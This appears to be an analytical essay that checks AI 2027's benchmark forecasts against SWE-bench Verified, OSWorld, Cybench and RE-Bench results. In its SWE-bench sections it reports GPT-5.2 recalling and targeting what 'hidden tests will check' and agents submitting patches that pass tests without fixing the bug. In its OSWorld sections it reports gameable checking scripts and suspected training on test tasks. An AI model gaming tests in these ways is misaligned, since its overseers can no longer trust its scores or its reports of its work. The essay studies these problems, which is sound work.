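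In a second experiment, they deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked models to write them again. They then counted how many runs of five consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) exactly matched the developers' version. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks but was at most 18% on other benchmarks.

The 53% shows that models are familiar with popular projects in general. The further 23 points suggest extra exposure to these twelve projects or to the tasks themselves. But they don't show how many points that exposure adds to a benchmark score, because an agent that can search the code may find the right file without remembering it.

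OpenAI tested whether models had memorized the answers to particular tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, while another model judged how much they revealed. Given only one task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI concluded that all the leading models it tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks, but it did not say how many tasks.

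One of OpenAI's examples shows how a model can use memory to pass an unfair test. The tests for a Django task require a setting, edit_only, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and decided to implement it because "hidden tests will check new behavior".

The best estimate of the effect on scores comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the bug reports, rearranged the code within files and rewrote the parts near the bug. They also renamed files, functions and classes consistently, so that a class named QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Four models, including GPT-5.1, scored 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised projects, and the renaming lowered scores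 the most.

Disguising code might lower scores by making the code harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks created after the models' release, which the models could not have memorised. The disguise again made the models take more steps, but their scores held up. This control is convincing, but some of the points lost in the first experiment may reflect ordinary familiarity with a project, which its human maintainers also have. Three of the four models were also small and cheap.

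If the leading models of August 2025 had a similar advantage, they would have scored between 60% and 69% on disguised code. Correcting for memory would then lower their scores more than correcting for faulty tests would raise them. The gain since the spring would change less, because o3's starting score of 72% presumably included a similar advantage.

### Scores above the ceiling

Claude Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks in April 2026. Even if all of them were among the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, the model passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 20. The faulty tasks therefore did not cap published scores at 83.6%, the score for passing every task except those 82. The models either worked out what the tests required or had memorized it, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

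Anthropic checked for memorised answers by having another Claude model compare each patch with the developers' fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised it. Anthropic told the Claude model doing the checking to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce, and added a simple rule that flagged copied comments. If any model's attempt at a task looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all the models.

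At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained.

Mythos Preview's score matters more for the forecast than its lead over older models. Its score stayed roughly the same as Anthropic put suspicious tasks back in, so it must have scored well above 85% on the tasks that looked clean. The older models' scores fell as those tasks returned, and Anthropic acknowledged that this pattern would be expected if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. Counting every removed task as a failure would put its score between 79% and 86%. That rule is surely too harsh, because a model can write a fix that resembles the developers' without having memorised theirs. In one case, the model worked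 out and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the official one.

An obvious weakness of the check is that Anthropic used its own model to audit its own model. Anthropic published less about Opus 4.7. According to the blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic said in a footnote to the announcement that the improvement over Opus 4.6 held after it excluded suspicious problems, but it did not identify those problems.

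In February, OpenAI went further and concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its evidence did not fully support this, because it included no estimate of how many points memorisation added. Results on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, also weaken the conclusion. OpenAI's probe found that memorisation was rarer and milder there, and no model could recite a complete repair. Yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memorisation probably helped Mythos Preview with some of the unfair tasks, but it is unlikely to account for most of the jump from 81% to 94%.

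### What a passing patch is worth

A model can also pass the tests with code that maintainers would reject. In METR's study, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of those. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

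Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported bug. In an earlier study of 18 larger tasks, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that still needed more tests, better formatting or a clean-up. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of these problems.

The reviews also showed progress that the benchmark hardly measures. Between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, METR saw improvement mainly in code quality. Earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored much higher on the benchmark than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Changes in the score can therefore understate or overstate how much more useful agents have become.

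This limits what we can conclude from the missed target. The miss is fair evidence that in August 2025 the best models still could not reliably fix some clearly described bugs, even in projects they had very likely seen in training, but it is weak evidence against AI 2027's claim that coding agents would sometimes save people hours or days. Most software engineers work on private code that no model has seen, and they often get requests much vaguer than a well-written bug report.

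## The OSWorld targets of 65 and 80 percent

AI 2027 forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. On the corrected version of the test, the best score by 31 August 2025 was 60.8%. A system that ran every task ten times passed 65% on 3 October, and a single model did so on 24 November. Agents came closer to meeting the 80% target on time. A specialised model averaged 80.4% on 20 April 2026, ten days before the end of the period, and Anthropic published a score above 80% five weeks later. These dates make the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it was for the original OSWorld, on which the same systems usually scored about eight points lower.

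### One task and its checking script

In one OSWorld task, a user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The agent has to work out that this means cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser to recognise visitors, and delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome.

In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a program starts each task by restoring a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) to a saved state and opening whatever the task needs. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, then replies with a line of code for an action, such as clicking a certain point on the screen. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. Each round is a step. The task ends when the agent declares it finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

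A checking script then copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine and looks for Amazon's cookies. If none are left, the agent passes, however it got rid of them. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would presumably pass, even though this would log the user out of other sites.

For other tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, the script might compare the saved file with a correct one. For a task with two parts, it might check that the agent both exported the right file and sent an email. The developers, nine of them computer science students, wrote 134 checking functions and spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks.

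Of the 369 tasks, 30 are deliberately impossible, typically because the user asks for a feature that the program doesn't have. An agent passes these by declaring them impossible, so one that declared every task impossible would score about 8%. The best model in the 2024 paper scored 12.24%. Most later tests use 361 tasks, omitting eight that need a Google Drive account.

### Where the human score comes from

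AI 2027 put a typical skilled non-expert at 70%, close to the only human result available, the 72.36% that Xie and colleagues measured. Their subjects were computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or used the programs. Half the tasks took them less than two minutes, but many took 15 minutes or more.

Computer science students failed more than a quarter of these short tasks, and the paper doesn't analyse their mistakes. In a later review of the benchmark, Epoch AI assumed the causes were a mixture of unclear instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. Unfamiliar software must have played a part too, since someone who edits images every week would surely find the right menu in GIMP, the test's image editor, faster than a student who has never opened it.

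A score of 72% is roughly what a competent beginner gets, with some points lost because of problems with the test itself. An agent with the same score isn't necessarily as capable as people who use these programs at work.

### The July 2025 revision

OSWorld relies on real websites and programs, which change. One task became impossible as written when speedtest.net removed an option to export data. Some shopping sites blocked the agents as bots. Other tasks had been unclear from the start. One was to join two tables, with no instructions for handling the second header row. Another was to set a custom background in VS Code, a code editor. The benchmark's developers had marked this as impossible, but models managed it by installing an extension.

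In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, describes the repairs. The lab had collected about 300 complaints, and roughly ten people spent two months on them. They mainly rewrote the checking scripts and tried not to change the instructions, so that scores would stay comparable. Many scripts now accept more than one right answer or ignore small differences in colour and formatting. The team also replaced some of the websites that blocked agents.

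Another problem was that developers ran the test on their own computers, and some had altered tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab moved the test to Amazon's cloud and offered to run other teams' agents there itself. It lists the results of those runs as verified.

Most of the complaints came from organisations that build such agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. A company has much more reason to report a script that unfairly fails its agent than one that unfairly passes it, so the corrected version may well be easier.

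### How much easier the new version is

In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, a critic objected that the post had compared a forecast about one benchmark with scores from another, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost eight points higher on the new version. The post's author replied that Operator scored seven points lower, so the new version wasn't clearly easier. The critic partly conceded, but the other scores support his original objection.

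| System | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 35.8% |
| GTA1 with o3, 100 steps | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| GTA1 with GPT-5 | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| Operator, 200 steps on the old version and 50 on the new | 38% | 31.3% |
| Operator, 50 steps on both | 32.6% | 31.3% |

GTA1 is an agent framework that proposes several actions at each step and has a model choose one. *GTA1* (2025) reports the framework's score of 45.2%, and the 55.6% comes from the critic's comment. The new scores are in *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official results that the company Yutori keeps up to date.

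The first three systems all gained 7.8 or 7.9 points. Operator's score fell, mostly because it was allowed fewer steps. OpenAI reported 38% with 200 steps. Steel.dev, a website that collects published scores, lists 32.6% for the same system with 50 steps, close to the 31.3% it scored with 50 steps on the new version. The post's author rejected this explanation because Operator did no better with 100 steps than with 50 on the new version. On the old version, however, it apparently gained more than five points between 50 steps and 200. XLANG Lab also ran its own software around a version of the model that OpenAI offers to developers, so the two columns may not describe quite the same system.

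If the other three systems are typical, 65% on the original OSWorld corresponds to about 73% on OSWorld-Verified. This estimate is based on one model tested alone and one framework tested with two models, and it may not hold at higher scores.

The post's author also argued that the target had kept its meaning, since skilled people score about 70% on both versions. The critic asked whether anyone had measured this. XLANG Lab's announcement shows that the critic was right to doubt it, because its human score of about 72% comes from the original study. If faulty scripts also failed some of the students in that study, people would score higher on the corrected version, reaching about 80% if they gained as much as the agents did.

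The developers ask on the benchmark's website, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, that anyone who runs the new version, OSWorld-Verified, compare the result with other results on that version. Under that rule the forecast can't be scored, because it was for the old version, which few people ran after July 2025. The practical solution is to compare the forecast's 65% directly with OSWorld-Verified scores, keeping in mind that *AI 2027* probably meant something harder.

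### The scores from 2025 and 2026

The table shows the leading scores over time. Some come from XLANG Lab's official results and others from the developers' announcements, as Yutori and Steel.dev list them. A dash means these sources give no step limit.

| Date | System | Type | Version | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Single model | Original | 200 | 38% |
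| July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | Framework | Original | 100 | 45.2% |
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Single model | Verified | 50 | 43.9% |
| 4 August 2025 | CoAct-1 | Framework | Verified | 150 | 60.8% |
| 18 August 2025 | AutoGLM-OS | Single model, specialised | Verified | 50 | 47.3% |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single model | Verified | 100 | 61.4% |
| 3 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten runs | Framework | Verified | 100 | 69.9% |
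| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Single model | Verified | – | 66.3% |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, ten runs | Framework | Verified | 100 | 72.6% |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single model | Verified | – | 72.7% |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Single model | Verified | – | 75.0% |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Single model | Verified | – | 79.6% |
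| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | Single model, specialised | Verified | 100 | 80.4% |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Single model | Verified | 100 | 83.4% |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework | Verified | 100 | 90.2% |

### The state of play in August 2025

CoAct-1, the leader at the deadline, combines three models (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *CoAct-1*). One plans and divides up the work, one writes and runs code, and one looks at the screen and clicks. To shrink all the images in a set of nested folders, a clicking agent would have to open them one after another, and a single misplaced click could spoil the job. The programming model can do all of it with one short script. CoAct-1 averaged about ten steps per task, compared with 15 for GTA1.

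The system scored 60.8%, about 15 tasks short of the 65% target. On the original OSWorld, it might have scored around 53%, or 12 points short.

Single models did much worse. AutoGLM-OS, a small model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI had specialised for operating computers, scored 47.3% on 18 August, although it could write code. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%, 21 points below the target and only six above Operator's 38% from January. The footnote forecast what agents would score, and CoAct-1 is an agent by any ordinary definition. There is still some reason to judge the forecast by single models, since AI 2027 named Operator as the starting point and Operator had no separate programming model to help it. The footnote also doesn't exclude writing code, though it may have been written mostly with clicking and typing in mind. Agent S2.5 with o3, a framework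 that never wrote code, reached 56.0% on 31 July, so whether to count agents that write code matters less than whether to judge by frameworks or single models.

AI 2027 did not set a step limit either. CoAct-1 scored 39.8% with a limit of 15 steps, 56.4% with 50, 59.9% with 100 and 60.8% with 150. Since doubling the limit from 50 to 100 added only 3.5 points, and raising it to 150 added less than one more, a higher limit would probably not have brought CoAct-1 to 65%.

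### Ten runs and a judge

The first score above 65% came from Agent S3, a framework by the company Simular. With GPT-5, it scored 62.6% on a typical run. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) raised this to 69.9% by running each task ten times and choosing one of the results.

Choosing the best run is difficult because a run can consist of a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant. A model therefore compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes down what changed. For a click, it also gets an enlarged picture of the area around the pointer, so that it can detect, for example, that a Save button didn't respond. These notes form a short account of each run. Another model reads all ten accounts together and picks the best run.

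Comparing the accounts directly helps a lot. When a model rated each of ten GPT-5 Mini runs separately, from 1 to 5, the OSWorld score was 50.4%, hardly better than the 49.8% of a single run. Comparing the accounts side by side raised the score to 60.2%.

The judge has no access to the checking script, so 69.9% is a parallel-attempt score, not pass@k. Such a score is still harder to accept on OSWorld than on SWE-bench Verified, because many everyday errands can't be attempted in copies that are later discarded. A programmer can try ten repairs in ten copies of a project and throw nine away, and developers can do the same with virtual machines. But AI 2027's own example of a request to a computer-using agent is ordering a burrito, and an agent that tries this ten times may place ten orders.

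It is also slow. One run of Agent S3 took about 15 minutes per task on average, while the students' median was under two.

For ordinary use, the better date is 24 November 2025, when Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, a single model. That was 12 weeks after the deadline, while Agent S3's score came less than five weeks after it. The 66.3% is Anthropic's own figure, and XLANG Lab's official list had no single model above 65% until Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026. But there is little reason to doubt Anthropic's figure, because XLANG Lab measured 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly more than the 61.4% Anthropic had announced. In December, a framework by the company UiPath that used Opus 4.5 without a separate coding tool also scored 67.1% on the official list.

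Epoch AI faced the same question in its review of the 2025 forecasting survey. It first gave Opus 4.5's 66.3% as the best score at the end of the year, and later changed this to 72.6%, which Agent S3 reached with five runs by GPT-5 and five by Opus 4.5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues present that score as better than human performance. It exceeds the students' 72.36% by less than one task, and the students had no judge to pick the best of ten attempts.

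If the target was really 73% on the new version, Agent S3 fell just short in December. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent was the first framework to exceed it, with 74.5% on 25 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 was the first single model, with 75.0% on 5 March. On this stricter reading, the first target was met about six months late.

### A score that may not count

In October 2025 a little-known company, AGI Inc., claimed that its system OSAgent had scored 76.26%. That was six points above Agent S3's score and would have been the first result clearly above the students'.

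According to Steel.dev, the company had trained OSAgent on OSWorld's virtual machines by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. Readers soon suspected that the training had included the actual test tasks. If so, the model could have learned what each checking script accepts, even where the instruction is ambiguous, and a high score would show that it had memorized the 361 tasks. If the training used different tasks in the same programs, the score would be legitimate, although the model might not do as well on other software.

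The official leaderboard listed the result but later removed it, and Yutori's August 2026 copy doesn't include it. AGI Inc. stood by its claim and let people download the results. But a record of successful runs can't show what the model was trained on, and the company didn't name the base model.

It seems best to leave out OSAgent's score of 76%. Counting it would not change the earliest date for the 65% target, because Agent S3 had already passed that mark. It would move the date for a single model from November to October, and the date on the stricter reading from February to October. It would not affect the 80% target.

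The suspicion could apply to others, though less strongly. OSWorld's tasks and scripts are public, and Epoch AI rates the risk that training data includes them as medium.

### The second target

AI 2027 forecast a score of 80% on OSWorld for early 2026 and equated this with a skilled non-expert. Its footnote for mid-2025 had put the same kind of person at 70%. The higher number can't have come from a new measurement, because no study had found a human score of 80% and the corrected version didn't exist yet. The inconsistency affects the forecast's comparison with humans, but not the forecast score. Going by the students' 72.36%, agents had matched a skilled non-expert by the end of 2025, before the date of the second target.

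By Eli Lifland's rule of counting to the end of each period, the deadline for early 2026 is 30 April.

Scores rose quickly that winter. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7% in February, GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 79.6% on 7 April, less than two tasks short of the 80% target. On 20 April, XLANG Lab listed a score of 80.4% for Holo3, a model that the French-founded H Company had specialised for operating computers.

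So the target was met on time, but only just. The 80.4% is an average of two runs that differed by several points, and one of them must have fallen below 80%. Holo3 is also a specialist model, while AI 2027 describes general agents that also write code and do research. The next scores above 80% came from the company Pointer on 21 May. Its framework scored 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 81.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic followed on 28 May with 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. If only general models count, the forecast was three to four weeks late, depending on whether frameworks are allowed.

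Even that may be too harsh, because Anthropic changed the software it uses for the benchmark before testing Opus 4.8. It repaired a tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen, and it set a limit of 128,000 tokens for each turn. In June it published a new score for Mythos Preview with this software, 85.4% instead of 79.6%. Mythos Preview was apparently already good enough for 80% in April, and the faulty zoom tool may have kept it just below that score. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.8 might have scored only about 78% with the old software. Since a change in the testing software can move a score by about six points, a gap of a few weeks between forecast and result doesn't mean much.

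The change of version matters more. If 80% on the original OSWorld corresponds to about 88% on the new one, only one system on the official list has reached that level. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can write code, scored 90.2% on 25 July 2026, almost three months after the deadline. The best single models were still slightly below 88% in August. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, and XLANG Lab's list shows 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. However, it is doubtful that the eight-point difference holds at scores this high, since the highest score in the comparison was 63.4%.

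### What a high score means

Epoch AI looked at every OSWorld task to find out what high-scoring agents can do. One reviewer sorted the tasks, and another checked a random sample.

AI 2027 called OSWorld's tasks basic, and most of them are. A typical task, such as filling the background of an open image with green, takes six actions. Only about 12% take more than 20 actions, and 5% take more than 50. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

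Many OSWorld tasks require little use of menus and buttons. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. One task is to fill each blank cell of a table with the value above it, which a script can do in a fraction of a second. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets even though nobody had given it a coding tool. A higher score may therefore come from better programming rather than better use of menus and buttons. This helps explain why CoAct-1 was so far ahead of single models in August 2025.

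This makes no difference to a user who only wants the spreadsheet finished, but it matters for programs and websites that offer no such shortcut. In AI 2027's story, people ask their agents to sum the month's expenses in a spreadsheet and to order food. OSWorld tests the spreadsheet task fairly well but the food order poorly. Its scripts check only the final state of the computer, so they don't measure whether an agent would have asked before spending money.

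Often the hardest part of a task is guessing what the user wants. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean aligning the text or the box, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating a computer.

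About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which can lower or raise a score. A task about rental cars mentions only the dates, but its grading script also requires a pick-up time of noon. In another task, a user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet. The script checks only that the zoom has gone down from 260%, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%. Because some errors help the agent, scores above 90% are possible. But an agent that scores near 90% has few fair tasks left to solve, and small differences at that level mean little.

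The test also keeps changing. Around 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and the task's script relies on particular elements of TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign could make the task impossible. XLANG Lab also changed another 10% of the instructions between July 2025 and Epoch AI's review, when the best scores were close to 70%. If those edits removed unfair obstacles, part of the rise in scores since August 2025 came from changes to the test rather than better agents. Epoch AI also found that the July revision had changed most of the instructions, which is more than XLANG Lab's description suggests.

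None of this could account for the whole rise from 44% to 86% among general models in a year, but it makes the exact dates uncertain, because a difference of a few points can shift a date by weeks or months.

### Longer tasks

When XLANG Lab announced the corrected version in July 2025, it acknowledged that it had avoided tasks that take a long time, require professional knowledge or involve watching video. It planned to release a version with such tasks that autumn. On 26 June 2026, it announced OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long, realistic computer tasks.

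The best agent in the accompanying paper fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, while single models were scoring about 85% on OSWorld-Verified that month. The two numbers are compatible because errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each short part right 85% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would complete ten such parts in a row about 20% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real agents notice some of their errors and the new tasks aren't simply chains of old ones.

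OpenAI has since used OSWorld 2.0 to test GPT-5.6, and Meta has used it to test Muse Spark 1.1, which scores 80.7% on OSWorld-Verified. AI 2027 set no target for tasks as long as those in OSWorld 2.0, so the low score on that benchmark doesn't count against its forecasts.

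## The early 2026 targets on Cybench and RE-Bench

AI 2027's next benchmark targets, for early 2026, were 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench (a set of hacking problems), and 1.3 on RE-Bench (a set of AI research problems). At the end of 2025, the best published scores were 82% on Cybench and 1.13 on RE-Bench. The Cybench score was one or two problems short of its target, with four months to go. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, which is too few to tell how close it came to the target.

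### Agent-1 and the April deadline

All three numbers are for Agent-1, a model made by OpenBrain. In the story, the company finishes training it in late 2025 and at first uses it only internally, mainly to speed up its own research. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several competitors have caught up with its previous public model. The AI Futures Project compares Agent-1 to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". The model solves well-specified programming problems very fast but does badly at simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing an unfamiliar video game.

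A footnote to that comparison gives the scores and their human equivalents. A score of 85% on Cybench would match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take such a team four hours. A score of 1.3 on RE-Bench would match top experts given eight hours for a well-defined piece of AI research engineering. AI 2027 used a much lower human standard for OSWorld, that of a skilled non-expert.

The deadline of 30 April 2026 is an inference from Eli Lifland's end-of-period rule, because his comment under wingspan's post worked out only the mid-2025 date. Another footnote supports the inference by implying that OpenBrain's releases in the story are eight months apart, and the end of April 2026 is eight months after the end of August 2025.

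The exact day matters less here than it did for the mid-2025 targets because this forecast covered almost 13 months instead of five. A one-month delay would mean that progress took about 8% longer than forecast, compared with 20% for the earlier targets.

### Hacking as a contest

Cybench consists of 40 problems from four professional capture-the-flag competitions. The organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, where players shouldn't be able to reach it, such as in the database behind a deliberately insecure website. A team has to find the weakness, use it to get the flag, and submit the flag as proof. For example, if the site's login page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, a player can type a database command instead of a name and read the flag in the reply.

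An agent can attempt these problems either with a list of intermediate steps toward the flag or unguided, with only the problem itself. The scores below all use the unguided setting.

Cybench is simpler to score than SWE-bench Verified because the flag is either right or wrong. A test can't reject a correct solution for using an unexpected method. US government evaluators included Cybench in their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model, according to a report from NIST (2024), the US standards institute.

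### What AI 2027 meant by 85 percent

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of AI 2027's companion papers, gives scoring rules for Cybench, though none were published for SWE-bench Verified. An agent may make up to ten submissions per problem and is told after each one whether the flag was right. It may spend no more on computing than it would cost to pay a human to do the same job. For example, if a specialist on $100 an hour would need four hours, the agent has $400.

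So at least one AI 2027 author did think in terms of cost, as a critic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* had assumed for SWE-bench Verified. But he was also willing to count several attempts.

Allowing ten attempts is easier to defend in a hacking contest than in bug fixing, because a hacker who has the flag usually knows it, and the organisers reject a wrong one at once. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), a mid-year check on a forecasting survey, did not count o3's 71.7% on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, on the grounds that it was the best of five attempts.

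Dean expected the best model inside the leading company to go from 40% in December 2024 to 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. He fitted an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds are 2 to 3 at 40% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so they grow sixfold in a year. Over the next four months they would grow by the cube root of six, about 1.8, to a little over 7 to 1, which gives a score of 88% at the end of April 2026. The target of 85% is slightly lower, which makes sense for a publicly released model, because Dean expected internal models to be ahead of public ones.

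The comparison with a professional team needs some care. Each of the 40 problems was solved by at least one team in the original competitions, and the fastest team's time ranges from two minutes to 25 hours. Contest problems are also easier than ordinary hacking of the same length, because they are more clearly specified and the players know that a solution exists. Dean assumed that a team that didn't know this would typically have to try about five approaches before one worked.

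He therefore divided contest times by five to estimate what he called the hacking horizon. This is the length of real hacking task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would take. Four hours of contest time thus corresponds to 48 minutes of real hacking, close to the 50 minutes he forecast for December 2025. So the footnote's claim that Agent-1 would match a top team for four hours fits his figures only if it refers to contest problems.

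### From 14 problems to about 33

The best Cybench score was 35% at the end of 2024, or 14 of the 40 problems. A year later it was 82%, according to a review by Epoch AI, which also gives the survey's median forecast as 62%. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so a single run on all 40 can score 80% or 82.5%, but not 82%. The figure must be rounded, averaged over several runs, or based on fewer problems. It corresponds to about 33 of the 40 problems, and the target requires 34.

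The average gain in 2025 was almost four points a month. A fifth of that pace would have been enough to get from 82% to 85% by the end of April. A score of 85% was therefore very likely published before the deadline, though this is inferred from the trend, not from a dated result. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April also suggests that models could reach 85% by then.

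An agent needed to solve only one or two of the seven Cybench problems still unsolved at the end of 2025 to reach the target. Those problems were presumably among the hardest, and progress can stop just short of a target, as it did when SWE-bench Verified scores stayed at 81% for more than four months. But the models that stalled on SWE-bench Verified needed to solve about 20 more tasks.

The December 2025 result of 82% is also very close to Dean's forecast of 80%. His forecast allowed ten attempts at each problem, but Epoch AI's review doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 82%. Progress was about on schedule if the model had ten attempts, and faster than Dean expected if it had only one. His forecast was also for the best internal model, and an unreleased model may have scored higher than any published result.

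A high Cybench score is weak evidence of how an agent would do against a real target. In its early 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project judged AI systems very strong at helping human hackers but found it "unclear how good AIs are on their own". Agents in an unguided Cybench run work on their own, so the project evidently didn't think contest scores settled the question. Competitors also often publish their solutions after a contest, and some of these may be in the models' training data.

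### How RE-Bench scores research

RE-Bench, which METR created to measure the automation of AI research, has seven open-ended problems in machine learning. One is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model. Another is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The agent starts with working code and tries to improve the result as far as it can, with no pass or fail mark.

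Because the results come in different units, METR converts each to a scale on which the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1. For example, suppose the starting kernel takes 10 milliseconds, the experts' version takes 6 and the agent's takes 5. The experts saved 4 milliseconds and the agent saved 5, so on a simple linear scale the agent scores 5/4, or 1.25.

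The final score is the average over the seven problems, so very good results on some can make up for poor results on others. For example, an agent with scores of 2.4, 2.2, 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 would average 1.3, exactly the target. It would reach the level AI 2027 assigns to top experts despite doing worse than the reference solution on two problems.

That is possible because some problems leave much more room for improvement than others. The 2025 survey's organisers put the highest possible score at 1.25 on one problem and 2.53 on another. The average of all seven maximums is 1.82, well above the target of 1.3.

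### Five problems out of seven

At the end of 2024 the best score was 0.61, which Epoch AI credits to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the end of 2025 it was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the score had kept rising at the same rate for four more months, it would have reached 1.30 at the end of April 2026, very close to AI 2027's target.

However, Gemini 3 Pro's score covers only five of the seven problems, and the other two could raise or lower the average a lot. The table shows what it would have scored on all seven under different assumptions about those two.

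| Average score on the two missing problems | Average on all seven |
|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement on the starting code) | 0.81 |
| 1.13 (same as on the other five) | 1.13 |
| 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 2.52 (the maximum, if these are the two problems with the most room) | 1.53 |

A score of 1.73 on the missing problems would have been unusually good for this model, so the model was probably below the target. But the range runs from well below 1 to well above 1.3, and the gain from 0.61 to 1.13 may be partly due to the choice of problems.

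Epoch AI also thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had evaluated them, so 1.13, the best published score, may not have been the best that a late-2025 model could achieve. Google had its own reason to run such tests, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research and development among four areas in which future models might pose severe risks.

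Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026, before the deadline. According to the blogger Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine learning research, and some impressive results, but gave no details. The model reached no new alert threshold in Google's safety tests. It may well have scored above 1.13 on RE-Bench, but the size of the improvement is unknown, so it seems best to leave the target of 1.3 ungraded.

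Even a score of 1.3 on RE-Bench would not have confirmed the same chapter's claim that OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI than without it, doing in a week what used to take a week and a half. The 50% figure takes into account the time experiments take to run and the choice of which ones to run. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are unusually tidy. They give quick feedback and seldom require work on several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

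When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, it found that the speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its new estimates of the speed-up at the end of 2025 were close to its original ones for the start of the scenario, even though the best RE-Bench score had almost doubled that year.

### Why Cybench came closer than SWE-bench Verified

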